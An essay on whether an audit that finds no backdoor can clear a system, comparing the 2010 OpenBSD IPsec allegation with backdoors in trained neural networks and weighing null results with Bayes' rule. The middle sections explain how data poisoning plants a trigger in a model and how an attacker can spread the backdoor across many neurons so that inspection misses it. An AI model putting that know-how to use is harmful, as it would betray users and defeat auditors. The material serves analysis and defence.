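# Whether an audit that finds no backdoor can clear a trained model: OpenBSD in 2010 and hidden triggers in neural networks

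## The question, and what a backdoor is in code and in a model

A backdoor is deliberately planted in a computer system so that whoever knows how to activate it can make the system do something its users have not agreed to. Sometimes a person alleges that a system contains a backdoor without giving evidence, and the public looks and finds nothing. How much should this reassure the people who depend on the system, and does the answer change when the system is a trained neural network instead of a program with readable source code?

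OpenBSD, a free operating system, is the example with readable source code. In December 2010 a former contractor alleged that the FBI had put backdoors into its encryption code. In the email, which Khandkar (2010) forwarded to a New York user group under the heading *Allegations regarding OpenBSD IPSEC*, the contractor blamed one developer by name and said "several other developers" were also responsible, but did not identify any line of code. The project responded with a code audit, a systematic reading of source code and its change history to find flaws.

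A search for backdoors that finds none has produced a null result, even if it finds ordinary bugs. To *clear* a system, the search must also lower the probability of a backdoor far enough that the accusation no longer affects a reasonable user's decision. This is a weaker standard than proving that no backdoor exists, and whether it is met depends on the decision. Someone who runs OpenBSD on a home web server might keep using it at a probability that would make an embassy replace it the same week. The same null result can therefore clear the system for the hobbyist but not for the embassy.

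### Intent and consent

Suppose a company runs a program that reads messages and blocks any that offer stolen card numbers. One of its programmers adds two lines at the top of the function that makes the decision:

```
if "blue heron" in message:
    return "allow"
```

The phrase "blue heron" is the *trigger*, the input or condition that activates a backdoor. The *payload* is what the system does once the trigger appears, which here is to let the message through before any of the legitimate checks run. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) set out to define "backdoor" rigorously and add two more parts: an input source (the text of the message) and a privileged state that the attacker could not otherwise reach (a delivered message full of card numbers). They chose these four parts as the minimum a backdoor needs to work. They define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises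 a system's expected security by giving access to otherwise privileged functionality or information.

The words "intentional" and "expected" do most of the work there. To pin them down, Thomas and Francillon model a system as a finite state machine, which is a list of the states the system can be in together with the conditions that move it from one to another. They draw this machine up several times over: as the developer has it in mind, as it really is, and as the user expects it to be. (There is also a version that an analyst reconstructs by taking the product apart. If the analysis succeeds, the backdoor shows up in it.) Different kinds of secret or not-so-secret entrance then appear in different versions of the machine:

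| Construct | In the developer's version? | In the actual system? | In the user's version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented maintenance access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | An outsider cannot tell | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | No | Yes | No |

Whether a mechanism is a backdoor depends partly on whether the owner consented to it. A manufacturer may keep an account on a router so that its technicians can make repairs. If the manual describes the account and the owner can switch it off, the owner expects it, and it is ordinary privileged access. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, gives the contrasting case of a router that accepts an undocumented built-in maintenance password. The two routers could run identical code and differ only in what the manufacturer told the owner, so an auditor who reads only the code cannot tell whether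 the access is a backdoor. Zdziarski does not count consent that is compelled or that the owner cannot withdraw. The definition also requires that some undisclosed person be able to control or reach the mechanism, which excludes malware that only destroys files and that nobody can control.

Intent is harder, because a programmer who wants a backdoor can leave in a bug on purpose. In November 2003 developers of Linux, another free operating system, came across these two lines in a copy of its source code, which McVoy (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, discussed on their mailing list:

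```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

This code would have given full control of the machine to any program that called the function with an odd combination of options. It looks like an error check that returns an error if a program uses those options and the user's ID number is zero. But in the C language a test for equality takes two equals signs, and a single one assigns a value, so the line sets the user's ID to zero. *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, explains that user zero is "root", the account with permission to do anything on the machine. The assignment also has the value zero, which C treats as false, so the next line, which returns the error, never runs. When another developer asked whether this looked like an attempt to backdoor the kernel, McVoy agreed and admitted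 that he had missed the single equals sign.

Thomas and Francillon count any construct as intentional if its path from trigger to payload is explicit in the code. In their clearest deniable cases, the attacker instead exploits a memory error, such as an input too long for the space the program reserved for it, to reach a state that the written code never leads to. Applied strictly, the rule would make the Linux line an intentional backdoor. That is probably correct, but the rule seems to settle the question too quickly, since programmers often leave out an equals sign by accident, and doing so here would have produced exactly the same code. Evidence from outside the line helps more. Thomas and Francillon suggest checking the version history for who added a change and when, and asking whether the change had any legitimate reason. They concede that such arguments rest on human intuition and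 never amount to concrete proof of intent. In their view, a deniable backdoor and an accidental vulnerability are indistinguishable on technical grounds alone.

When auditors find a dozen security bugs but report "no backdoor", that null result depends on a dozen judgements about somebody's intentions, any of which could be wrong.

### Weights, and how training sets them

The developer of a neural network does not write rules like the one about the blue heron. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it in its introduction to the technology, such models learn to do tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. The network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and so named "neurons". Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the results and passes on a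 new number. Those connection strengths are the *weights*. For a whole layer the calculation is

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the numbers coming in, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ some constants that training also sets (people usually lump these in with the weights), and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

At the start of training, the weights are typically random and the output is rubbish. The developer feeds in an example with a known right answer, and a training program measures how far the network's output is from that answer. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over many examples, billions or trillions for the largest models. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever comes next. A developer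 typically trains a language model first on a huge, general collection of text (pre-training) and then on smaller, more specific material (fine-tuning). Nobody chooses the individual values at any stage. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as "large tables of numbers".

### The same rule without the line

Now suppose the company replaces its message filter with a neural network, and the dishonest programmer wants the same backdoor. One way to plant it is *poisoning*, which means tampering with a model's training data to give it a behaviour. The programmer adds some messages that offer card numbers, contain the words "blue heron" and carry the label "allow". Training then produces the backdoor, because changes to the weights that get these examples right reduce the error.

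(Terms vary here. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls some of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its weights directly. NIST's name for the trigger is a "backdoor pattern". Microsoft uses "model poisoning" for any hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training. Without a qualifier, "poisoning" means tampering with the data.)

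*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was one of the first papers to demonstrate a backdoor in a neural network. It described a street-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign had a particular sticker on it.

What might the rule look like inside? Take a network small enough to write out. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the message contains "blue" and 0 otherwise, $x_2$ the same for "heron", and $x_3$ the same for card numbers. An honest filter could compute the score $2x_3 - 1$ and block the message when the score is positive. A message with card numbers scores 1, so the filter blocks it. A message without them scores −1 and goes through. To add the backdoor, put in one neuron,

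$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

which is 1 when both words are present and 0 in every other case, and change the score to $2x_3 - 1 - 5h$. A message with card numbers still scores 1, even if it mentions a heron or something blue. With both words in it, the score drops to −4 and the message goes through.

In a network this small, an auditor could still find the rule, because the neuron $h$ does nothing else and the −5 stands out. But an attacker can replace $h$ with ten copies, each contributing −0.5, without changing the score. Each copy can then be made to respond to other words as well, so that it does part of the ordinary filtering, with the remaining weights adjusted to compensate. The network still lets the heron messages through, but no neuron serves only the backdoor and no single weight reveals it. Nothing in training favours keeping the rule in one dedicated neuron, because training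 measures only the error in the output. Gu and colleagues point out that the user usually specifies the network's architecture, so the attacker can't attach a separate trigger detector and has to fit it into the existing network by finding suitable weights.

A backdoor in a real model can be spread across many of its parts. Gaperon-8B is a language model with about eight billion weights. During pre-training, its makers planted a harmless trigger, a particular Latin phrase nine tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the model's recognition of the phrase to roughly ten attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The heads are spread over four layers, and none accounts for more than about 3% of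 the total effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which covers the same family of models, describes the triggers as using the models' existing language machinery rather than an isolated circuit. The researchers in both studies already knew the trigger, but an auditor investigating an accusation would not.

Intent is hard to establish in a model too. A network can pick up a lean towards "blue heron" with no attacker involved, for example because its training data included a birdwatching forum where the moderators never blocked anything. An accidental lean like this is the model's equivalent of a bug. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that, without some assumption about how the training data is structured, a planted backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

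A backdoor differs from a naturally occurring weakness at least in who can use it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) contrasts its backdoor with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Anybody might discover and exploit a natural weakness of that sort, whereas using the constructed backdoor requires a secret key that only the malicious trainer and chosen friends have. This distinction is sensible in principle but less useful to an auditor, who does not have the key and does not know whether one exists.

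### What an auditor could examine

With a model, "look for the backdoor" could mean searching any of three different things.

- **The program that runs the model.** This is ordinary software. It loads the weights, does the multiplications and returns the output. Microsoft notes that attackers can tamper with it in the ordinary way, for instance by putting malicious code in a model file so that merely loading the file runs it. Code audits and malware scanners are the right tools. But an honest program will faithfully carry out whatever the weights encode, so a perfect audit of it has no bearing on a rule like the heron one.
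- **The program and data that trained the model.** Poisoned examples would be in here, and so would any tampering with the training procedure, which NIST counts as a separate capability and takes to include such things as the random number generator. An auditor could search the data for card-number messages with the wrong label. The auditor would also need some reason to believe that this really was the data and code behind this model.
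- **The weights.** They are what users actually rely on, and they contain the backdoor if there is one. An attacker who controls them directly can also change them after training, and then the training data would contain nothing to find.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, counts an AI system as open source only if outsiders can get the weights, the code that trained the system and runs it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many developers release less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from closed-weight models, which outsiders can only send inputs to. The public therefore cannot inspect a closed-weight model the way people inspected OpenBSD in 2010, when anyone who doubted the code could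 download it, along with its change history, and read it.

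## What OpenBSD did in 2010 and what the review found

The accusation concerned OpenBSD's code for IPsec, a set of protocols that encrypt network traffic. Offices use IPsec to build virtual private networks (VPNs), which connect distant sites over the public internet. OpenBSD had offered the first free implementation of IPsec, and by 2010 many other projects and products contained large parts of it. OpenBSD could also use an add-on card for encryption. Smith's *OpenBSD 2.8 released* lists support for cards from Hifn and Broadcom among that release's improvements in 2000. A layer called the OpenBSD Cryptographic Framework (OCF) passed encryption requests from the IPsec code to the card's driver.

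### What Perry alleged

On 11 December 2010 Gregory Perry sent a private email to Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's founder and leader. Perry wrote that he had once been chief technology officer of NETSEC, a security contractor, and had arranged funding and donations for the OCF while consulting for the FBI. He said that his non-disclosure agreement with the FBI had recently expired, and that the FBI had put "a number of backdoors and side channel key leaking mechanisms" into the OCF. (A side channel gives away a secret through something other than a program's intended output, such as how long a calculation takes.) He said the purpose was to monitor the VPN of the Executive Office for United States Attorneys, which supports federal prosecutors.

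Perry said that Jason Wright and several developers he didn't name were responsible for the backdoors. He advised de Raadt to review all the code that Wright and the other developers from NETSEC had added to OpenBSD. He thought that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had probably stopped funding OpenBSD because it had learned of the backdoors. He also claimed that Scott Lowe, who wrote tutorials on running OpenBSD in virtual machines, was on the FBI's payroll.

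The text that Khandkar forwarded contains no file name, function, date of a change or description of how anybody would use the backdoors. Any of these would have given reviewers somewhere to start, but they had only a subsystem to read and some people to distrust.

Perry soon added detail in a statement that a reader pasted below iang's blog post *Threatwatch* (2010). He said the targets also included pf (OpenBSD's firewall) and the driver for gigabit network cards, and that NETSEC had donated engineers and equipment for all of these projects. He had left NETSEC in 2000. He had also been lead architect of the prosecutors' VPN, which ran at more than 235 locations. He said this VPN "later proved to have been backdoored by the FBI".

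OSNews thought all this circumstantial detail lent the story some credibility, but Perry's account still didn't include any code, and its mention of pf fits the timeline badly. An OSNews reader pointed out that pf's first commit was on 24 June 2001, after Perry had left NETSEC. He might have heard about pf later from somebody else, so the date doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that at least part of his account was second-hand.

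### Publication before investigation

De Raadt had not talked to Perry for nearly ten years and declined to talk to him now. On 14 December he posted the whole email to a public OpenBSD mailing list so that people who used the code could audit it, people who were angry at the story could take other action, and the accused could defend themselves if the story was false. He disliked making private mail public, but thought it a much smaller wrong than a government paying companies to get holes into free software. He also warned that the IPsec code had gone through ten years of changes and fixes, so the impact of the allegations was unclear.

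Wright, whom the email named, complained that de Raadt had published it without warning him or giving him a chance to explain himself first (SiliconANGLE, 2010). His complaint seems fair, since de Raadt could have sent him the email an hour before posting it and still have served all three of his purposes.

The next day de Raadt explained that OpenBSD, which is based in Canada, had kept American developers away from specifically cryptographic code because of American controls on exporting cryptography. They could work on everything else, including the parts of IPsec that do no encryption. In an exchange that Benji joined (*OpenBSD Paradox*, 2010), one critic objected that a dishonest developer could offer helpful code to an honest one working on the cryptography. The critic also noted that nobody had yet said the project was auditing anything. Benji suspected that the whole story was false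 but agreed that only an audit would repair the loss of trust. Marc Espie, an OpenBSD developer who was impatient with such talk, wrote that of course the project was going to check.

### Denials, and a missing witness

Wright answered on 15 December, writing, "I will state clearly that I did not add backdoors." Linux Journal's *Allegations of OpenBSD Backdoors May be True, Updated* quotes a paragraph of his message. He said he had mostly worked on device drivers that supported the framework. He did not believe he had touched the programs that manage keys, and he had rarely touched the internals of IPsec, naming cryptodev and cryptosoft as exceptions. He demanded an apology and invited an audit of everything he had committed to OpenBSD.

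Later accounts tend to omit those two exceptions. LinuxSecurity's *OpenBSD*, for example, reports de Raadt as saying that Wright had nothing to do with the OCF, but Wright named two pieces of cryptographic code he had worked on. An auditor should rely on Wright's own list, because it is less flattering to him and he had the most to lose by giving it.

Journalists found two men called Scott Lowe who fitted Perry's description, and both denied any connection with the FBI. One said he had never contributed code to OpenBSD and recommended it because he liked it. The other said he neither used nor recommended it.

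On 15 December Perry told eWEEK that he stood by the allegations and that the FBI had been weakening American infrastructure for surveillance. He told another reporter that he had "absolutely, positively nothing to gain" and had only wanted to prompt an audit. He said that if he could do it again, he would send an anonymous postcard to WikiLeaks.

Nobody else came forward to support Perry. The Register's *FBI 'planted backdoor' in OpenBSD* (2010) noted on the first day that his claims had no secondary source, and about a week later Duncan still had none to report in *openbsd lead believes backdoors didnt make it into the os*. An FBI spokesman had no comment. On a mailing list for FreeBSD, a related operating system, people proposed ways to get firmer evidence. In a discussion quoted by b. f. (2010) in *Allegations regarding OpenBSD IPSEC*, Rob Farmer suggested that Perry publish the non-disclosure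 agreement and that somebody file a Freedom of Information Act request. Farmer argued that the government could hardly refuse the request if the agreement really had expired. Garrett Wollman replied that it could, under the exemption for internal personnel matters. In the same thread, Kosela (2010) made the most useful request, asking Perry to publish the code or at least point to the right place in OpenBSD's source.

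Some outsiders thought the story improbable regardless of what the code contained. Schneier (2010), in *Did the FBI Plant Backdoors in OpenBSD?*, argued that planting a backdoor is very risky, and that code that large already has enough exploitable flaws to make finding them a better strategy than adding more. But I think those existing flaws would also make a planted one easier to hide.

In *OpenBSD IPSec "Backdoor"*, Ullrich (2010) wrote that his gut feeling was that the story was scaremongering or outright fraud, but that he had neither the time nor the skill to audit modern cryptographic code himself. Others found it hard to believe that readers of the code had missed a backdoor for ten years. Zalewski (2010), in *Allegations regarding OpenBSD IPSEC*, replied with a link to a news story about a critical Linux bug.

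### The review

Reviewers went through the current code and also its change history, work that de Raadt called "archeological". The history mattered because Perry's accusation was about people and dates, and because a later rewrite might have removed a backdoor from 2000.

The audit was a large but manageable job. *OpenBSD has Open Backdoored Software Distribution* (mrx, 2010) quotes an exchange in which someone asks where anyone would start and is told that the code in question is "a very small part of the tree". A commenter at OSNews explained that reviewers had to check that everything was right, rather than look for one obvious fault, and that this might take weeks or months.

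mrx also raised a problem that no amount of reading would solve. A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the machine, can add features that are absent from the source. Someone who audits the source and then builds it with a compiler they have not checked is still trusting the compiler.

Bugs turned up almost at once. Farmer had predicted that, with all the attention, somebody would probably find a minor bug in the network code, regardless of who had introduced it or whether it had anything to do with Perry. On 16 December, Weisgerber (2010) replied in *Allegations regarding OpenBSD IPSEC* with a link to the first fix. He said the bug was not a backdoor and that the code had followed the practice recommended at the time in the specification RFC 2451.

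By 21 December developers had found two bugs in the cryptographic code. One was a known weakness that an earlier fix had not fully removed, and fixing the other was close to routine maintenance. De Raadt also mentioned a small bug in the random-number code and an "extremely ugly" function he wanted to clean up. OpenBSD's change list for its next release includes a substantial rewrite of the random-number code, although the entry does not link it to the accusation.

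### The starting-value bug

The known weakness concerned the way OpenBSD began each encrypted message. A block cipher is a function $E$ that uses a secret key to scramble one block of data, typically 8 or 16 bytes, into another block of the same length. With a given key it always turns the same block into the same result, so an eavesdropper could spot repeated passages. Cipher block chaining (CBC) prevents this by mixing the previous scrambled block into each new one before encrypting it:

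$$C_i = E(P_i \oplus C_{i-1})$$

Here $P_i$ is a block of the message and $C_i$ is the scrambled block sent over the network. $\oplus$ (XOR) compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. XORing with the same block twice cancels out.

The first block of a message has no block before it, so the sender needs a starting value, called an initialisation vector, or IV. The IV does not have to be secret, but an attacker must not be able to predict it. Senders used to choose a random IV only for the first message, then use the last scrambled block of each message as the IV for the next. This meant generating fewer random numbers, at a time when few generators were both strong and fast. But anyone watching the network would already have seen that last block, and so would know the next IV in advance.

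Call that predictable value $V$. Suppose an attacker has recorded $C_{i-1}$ and $C_i$ from some earlier message and guesses that the hidden block $P_i$ was $G$. The attacker must also be able to get the sender to encrypt text of the attacker's choosing, under the same key and at the start of the next message. The attacker submits the block

$$X = V \oplus C_{i-1} \oplus G.$$

The sender XORs $X$ with the starting value $V$, as CBC requires, and encrypts the result. The two copies of $V$ cancel:

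$$E(X \oplus V) = E(C_{i-1} \oplus G).$$

The original block was $C_i = E(P_i \oplus C_{i-1})$. Since $E$ never turns two different blocks into the same one, the attacker sees $C_i$ again if $G$ equals $P_i$ and a different block if it doesn't.

In a four-bit example, the hidden block is 0110, the scrambled block before it is 1010 and the predictable starting value is 0011. The sender originally fed the cipher 0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100. To test the correct guess, 0110, the attacker submits 0011 ⊕ 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1111, and the sender feeds the cipher 1111 ⊕ 0011 = 1100, the same input as before. To test the wrong guess 0111, the attacker submits 1110, so the cipher gets 1101 and its output differs.

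The fix is to pick a fresh random starting value for each message, after the attacker has committed to $X$. The attacker can then make $V$ cancel only by luck.

An eavesdropper exploiting the bug could test one guess for one whole block with each attempt. An attacker who knows everything in the block except a four-digit code needs at most 10,000 attempts to find it. But if the block is eight unknown random bytes, there are $2^{64}$ candidates, about 18 billion billion, and the attack is useless. It also reveals nothing directly about the encryption key, whereas Perry had alleged mechanisms that leaked keys. *OpenBSD Founder Believes FBI Built IPsec Backdoor* (Schwartz, 2010) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who called it a neat attack but a total pain to use, and "certainly not an FBI backdoor in OpenBSD IPsec".

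### Why it looked like an accident

Angelos Keromytis, the architect and main developer of OpenBSD's IPsec code, had replaced the predictable starting values with random ones in the code that encrypted data on the computer's own processor. Nobody made the same change in the device drivers, which were Wright's area, so a machine that used an accelerator card for encryption could still be using the old method years after the software was fixed.

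De Raadt thought this was "just an accident", though a "pretty serious" one, because neither man was working for NETSEC when the fix went into one place and not the other. This timing is evidence against a plot, but the mistake looked bad to anyone who had just read Perry's email, since both men had done work for NETSEC. De Raadt said he had learned of that work only that week.

Dag-Erling Smørgrav, a FreeBSD developer, reviewed the same history in January 2011. His *OpenBSD IPSec backdoor allegations* (2011) describes Keromytis as someone who had worked on the IPsec code for years before NETSEC funded him to continue his existing work, who followed common practice, and who added the obvious fix once the attack became known. (Smørgrav had first called him a NETSEC employee, then corrected this.) Wright joined the company after Perry had left, and he left before anyone discovered the attack.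 Smørgrav admitted that he had no evidence to rule out Wright having "forgotten" the fix on purpose. He thought it much more likely that Wright had not realised the fix left out his drivers, or had not been paying attention, and that nobody else noticed. In his experience, this kind of mistake happens all the time in large software projects.

Smørgrav at first confused the bug with a far more damaging attack on the padding at the end of a message. A commenter corrected him and argued that the real flaw was of so little practical use that planting it would have been pointless. The weak method was also recommended practice. An agency that knew of the weakness early would not have needed to bribe anyone at OpenBSD, because developers who followed the recommendation were already putting the method into their products.

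The evidence from outside the code (who was involved, when, and what everyone else was doing) all points towards accident, but it doesn't prove what anyone intended. Thomas and Francillon hold that a deniable backdoor and an accidental vulnerability can't be told apart on technical grounds. This bug is a good example, because the code would look the same whether the fix was left out deliberately or by mistake.

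An older flaw fits Perry's story more closely, because it involves the company, the component and the government interest that the story requires. While under contract to NETSEC, Keromytis wrote the layer that passes requests from IPsec to the drivers. According to de Raadt, it contained an insecure idea called "half-IV", which the US government was promoting at the time. But the developers removed it soon after the contract ended, and de Raadt attributed it to the period rather than to malice. No one produced evidence that there was a secret instruction behind it, or that Wright, Keromytis or Lowe had planted anything.

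### What de Raadt concluded

De Raadt listed his conclusions as lettered points in a long message on 21 December. Kaminsky (2010), in *OpenBSD has Open Backdoored Software Distribution*, reproduces the two that caused most of the confusion. In point (g) de Raadt wrote, "I believe that NETSEC was probably contracted to write backdoors as alleged." In point (h) he wrote, "If those were written, I don't believe they made it into our tree," meaning OpenBSD's source code. He added that NETSEC might have deployed any such backdoors as its own product, and that he did not know whether Wright, Keromytis or others had known of such projects or taken part in them.

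Point (g) is about a company's business, so reading OpenBSD's code could not confirm or refute it. De Raadt had been surprised to learn that NETSEC "really was in that business", as he told a reporter. That makes a contract more plausible but doesn't show there was one.

The review bears only on point (h). De Raadt's suggestion of a separate product also fits the part of Perry's follow-up statement about the prosecutors' VPN. If NETSEC had added a backdoor to a copy of OpenBSD's public code and installed that copy in prosecutors' offices, Perry would have been right that the FBI had a backdoor in an OpenBSD-based system, and the public source code would still have been clean. There is no evidence that this happened, but an audit of the public code could not have ruled it out.

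De Raadt went further than the review could support when he wrote that he did not believe the two problems "or other problems not yet spotted" came from clear malice. He could judge the two known bugs by their dates and authors, but for bugs nobody had found, he had only his general trust in the people who wrote the code.

### Confession or exoneration

Kaminsky wrote "You had only one more sentence to read!" in reply to a post that presented the message as de Raadt's admission that OpenBSD had a backdoor. The poster had apparently stopped reading at point (g).

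Professional headlines also overstated what de Raadt had said. Schwartz's describes the FBI as building an IPsec backdoor, which de Raadt never said, although the line beneath it explains that the code was unlikely to have reached the finished system. Silicon UK's *OpenBSD Founder Blames Contractor, Not FBI, For Backdoor Plant* opens by treating the planting as a fact. Computerworld's *OpenBSD chief believes contractor tried to write backdoors* and Help Net Security's *OpenBSD headman believes contractor tried to insert backdoors* are closer, but de Raadt had not said that anyone tried. He believed that NETSEC probably had a contract, and left open whether anybody wrote the code.

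InfoQ made the opposite mistake and reported an overall conclusion that "there is no backdoor in OpenBSD". De Raadt had only stated a belief, one week into an unfinished review. He was pleased that people were finally auditing code "which many had assumed -- for far too long -- to be safe".

OpenBSD issued the starting-value fix as a patch for release 4.7. On New Year's Day, Nett (2011), in *OpenBSD CBC backdoor*, cited the patch as evidence, warning that CBC itself was easy to crack and "ideal for the FBI". But the weakness arises only when CBC's starting values are predictable, and the patch was meant to remove it.

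### The bounty

Smørgrav had offered money to anyone who could substantiate the accusation. Fouant (2010), in *Alleged backdoor in OpenBSD's IPSEC implementation*, put the sum at a few hundred dollars and doubted that it was worth risking a visit from "the men in black". In January, after a month of review and reading of the change history, Smørgrav wrote that there was still no sign that NETSEC had got tainted code into OpenBSD, or had even tried to. He kept the bounty open but relaxed its terms, so that a claimant had to show only that OpenBSD had been exploitable on 11 December 2010, the date of Perry's email, and not that it still was.

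The change was sensible because the review was altering the code that people were searching. Under the stricter terms, a claimant could have lost the money if a developer happened to tidy up the right function first. But Perry had described events from about ten years earlier. A backdoor planted in 2000 and removed by an ordinary rewrite in 2005 would not have qualified for the bounty, and only someone reading old versions in the change history could have found it.

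## What a search that finds nothing is worth

OpenBSD's reviewers found bugs but no backdoor. How much that should reassure anyone depends mostly on the review's *sensitivity*, the probability that it would have found a backdoor if there was one. A search also has a *false alarm rate*, the probability that it reports a backdoor when there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two:

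$$\text{odds after a null result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. The top of the fraction is the share of backdoored systems in which the search would find nothing, and the bottom is the corresponding share of clean systems.

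### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the mechanism and are not estimates for OpenBSD or any other system. Of 100,000 systems, 100 (0.1%) contain a backdoor. Somebody accuses 5% of the backdoored systems and 1% of the clean ones, so a backdoored system is five times as likely to be accused as a clean one. The accused systems are then 5 with a backdoor and 999 without, so the probability that an accused system has a backdoor is 5 in 1,004, or about 0.5%.

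Reviewers now search all 1,004 systems with a method that has a sensitivity of 0.6 and never raises a false alarm. They find 3 of the 5 backdoors. The other 2 are among the 1,001 systems with a null result, so the probability that any one of those systems has a backdoor is about 0.2%. If the sensitivity were 0.05, the reviewers could still truthfully report that they had searched these systems and found nothing. But they would find only 0.25 backdoors on average, and the probability after a null result would be about 0.47%, close to the 0.5% before the search.

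Bringing the probability back to 0.1% would take a sensitivity of 0.8, because the search has to catch four of the five backdoors. In general, a search needs a sensitivity of $1 - 1/k$ to cancel an accusation that multiplies the odds by $k$. If the accusation doubles the odds, the search has to catch half of all backdoors, and if it multiplies them by 100, the search has to catch 99%. A user who would replace the system only at a probability above 0.3% can keep it after a search with a sensitivity of 0.4 finds nothing.

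Leaving out false alarms is reasonable for source code, where anyone who reports a backdoor has to point to lines that other people can check. Where false alarms do happen, they weaken a null result. At a false alarm rate of 0.2, a null result from the search with sensitivity 0.6 multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, instead of by 0.4. If the sensitivity is no higher than the false alarm rate, a null result gives no reassurance, and for some backdoors in neural networks this is provably true of every efficient test.

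Reviewers can miss a backdoor by overlooking the flaw or by taking it for an accident. If they notice 80% of planted flaws and recognise 75% of those as deliberate, their sensitivity to backdoors is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. This figure understates the protection for users of the next release, because reviewers will fix a dangerous flaw even if they think it was an accident. But a planted bug that reviewers put down to carelessness is still a miss for somebody who wants to know whether the FBI could read their traffic in 2003.

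### What an unsupported accusation adds

The factor of five in the example is the weight given to the accusation. It is how often a real backdoor leads someone to make such an accusation, divided by how often people make one about a clean system. Real backdoors may seldom lead to accusations, because the people who know about them have strong reasons to keep quiet. People also accuse clean systems, whether as a hoax, out of a grudge or through an honest misunderstanding.

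Within an hour of the story appearing, commenters on Slashdot's *FBI Alleged To Have Backdoored OpenBSD's IPSEC Stack* (2010) were arguing about how likely an email like Perry's was with and without a real backdoor. One pointed out that nobody could prove the absence of backdoors, so a false accusation would be a good way to discredit OpenBSD. Others doubted that a real operation would rely on a non-disclosure agreement that expired after ten years, because governments keep classified material secret for much longer. If they were right, a real backdoor would rarely have led to such an email, so the email was weaker evidence than it looked.

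An accusation is good evidence when the accuser was in a position to know, would suffer for lying, and gives details that only an insider could know and that others can check. Perry met some of these conditions, since he had been NETSEC's chief technology officer and signed his name. An anonymous post claiming that a popular phone has a backdoor meets none of them. People write such posts about popular products whether or not the claims are true, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the post should hardly change the odds.

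*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) gives a lone witness much more weight. After $n$ ordinary events, simple induction puts the probability of an extraordinary one at $1/(n+2)$, which shrinks towards zero. The paper also models the witnesses, and finds that if one reports the extraordinary event while $n$ report ordinary ones, its probability approaches 0.5 as $n$ grows. Unreliable witnesses would be unlikely to agree so uniformly, so the agreement is evidence that witnesses are reliable, including the one who disagrees. For the worked example to reach 50%, the accusation would have to be 999 times more likely if a backdoor existed than if none did. That seems far too much weight to give an accuser like Perry. Most people who vouch for a piece of software do so because they have heard nothing bad about it, so their agreement is poor evidence of how reliable anyone is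 about secret contracts.

Details in an accusation can also make the search that follows more sensitive. Suppose reviewers notice 60% of the backdoors in the code they read, but have time to read only a twelfth of the operating system. If the accuser says only that there is a backdoor somewhere, the search's sensitivity is 0.6 × 1/12 = 0.05. If the accuser names a component that fits within that twelfth, the search's sensitivity to the alleged backdoor is 0.6. The same month of work, if it finds nothing, then lowers the probability to 0.2% instead of 0.47%. Names and dates narrow the search further, because reviewers can start with the changes that a particular person made in a particular year.

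The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes a similar point about claims in general in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), on her blog Error Statistics. Vague claims tend to be poorly tested because their defenders can reconcile them with almost anything. A claim with more content can fail in more ways. Her example of a vague claim, taken from Karl Popper, is the psychologist Alfred Adler's "inferiority complex", which seemed able to explain any behaviour.

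Perry's email was vague about the mechanism, since "side channel key leaking mechanisms" could describe many possible flaws. In a post to the security mailing list Full Disclosure titled *Allegations regarding OpenBSD IPSEC*, BMF (2010) warned that such a leak would be very hard to find, and that unit tests, which run small pieces of a program and check their output, would not help. Perry then extended the accusation to the firewall and a network driver, so finding nothing in the encryption framework does not clear either one.

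### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

BMF went on to complain that such an allegation is "impossible to prove that it isn't true", and that all anyone would ever be able to say is "We haven't found it yet." Behind this is an argument that people often make against null results:

1. The reviewers found no backdoor.
2. If there was a well-hidden backdoor, they might have found nothing either.
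3. An outcome that could happen either way is not evidence either way.
4. So the accusation stands exactly where it did before the review.

Step 3 is mistaken because an outcome can be possible under both hypotheses and still be much more likely under one. In the worked example, the better search always finds nothing in a clean system and finds nothing in a backdoored system 40% of the time, so that result is 2.5 times as likely if the system is clean.

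The philosopher of science Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever the evidence was more likely to turn up if the hypothesis was true than if it was false. It is strong evidence if the chance of finding something, were the hypothesis true, was high, and very weak if that chance was low. Sober thought the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives because people are used to the weak cases, where treating a small difference as no difference seems harmless. A fall from 0.5% to 0.47% is one of these weak cases.

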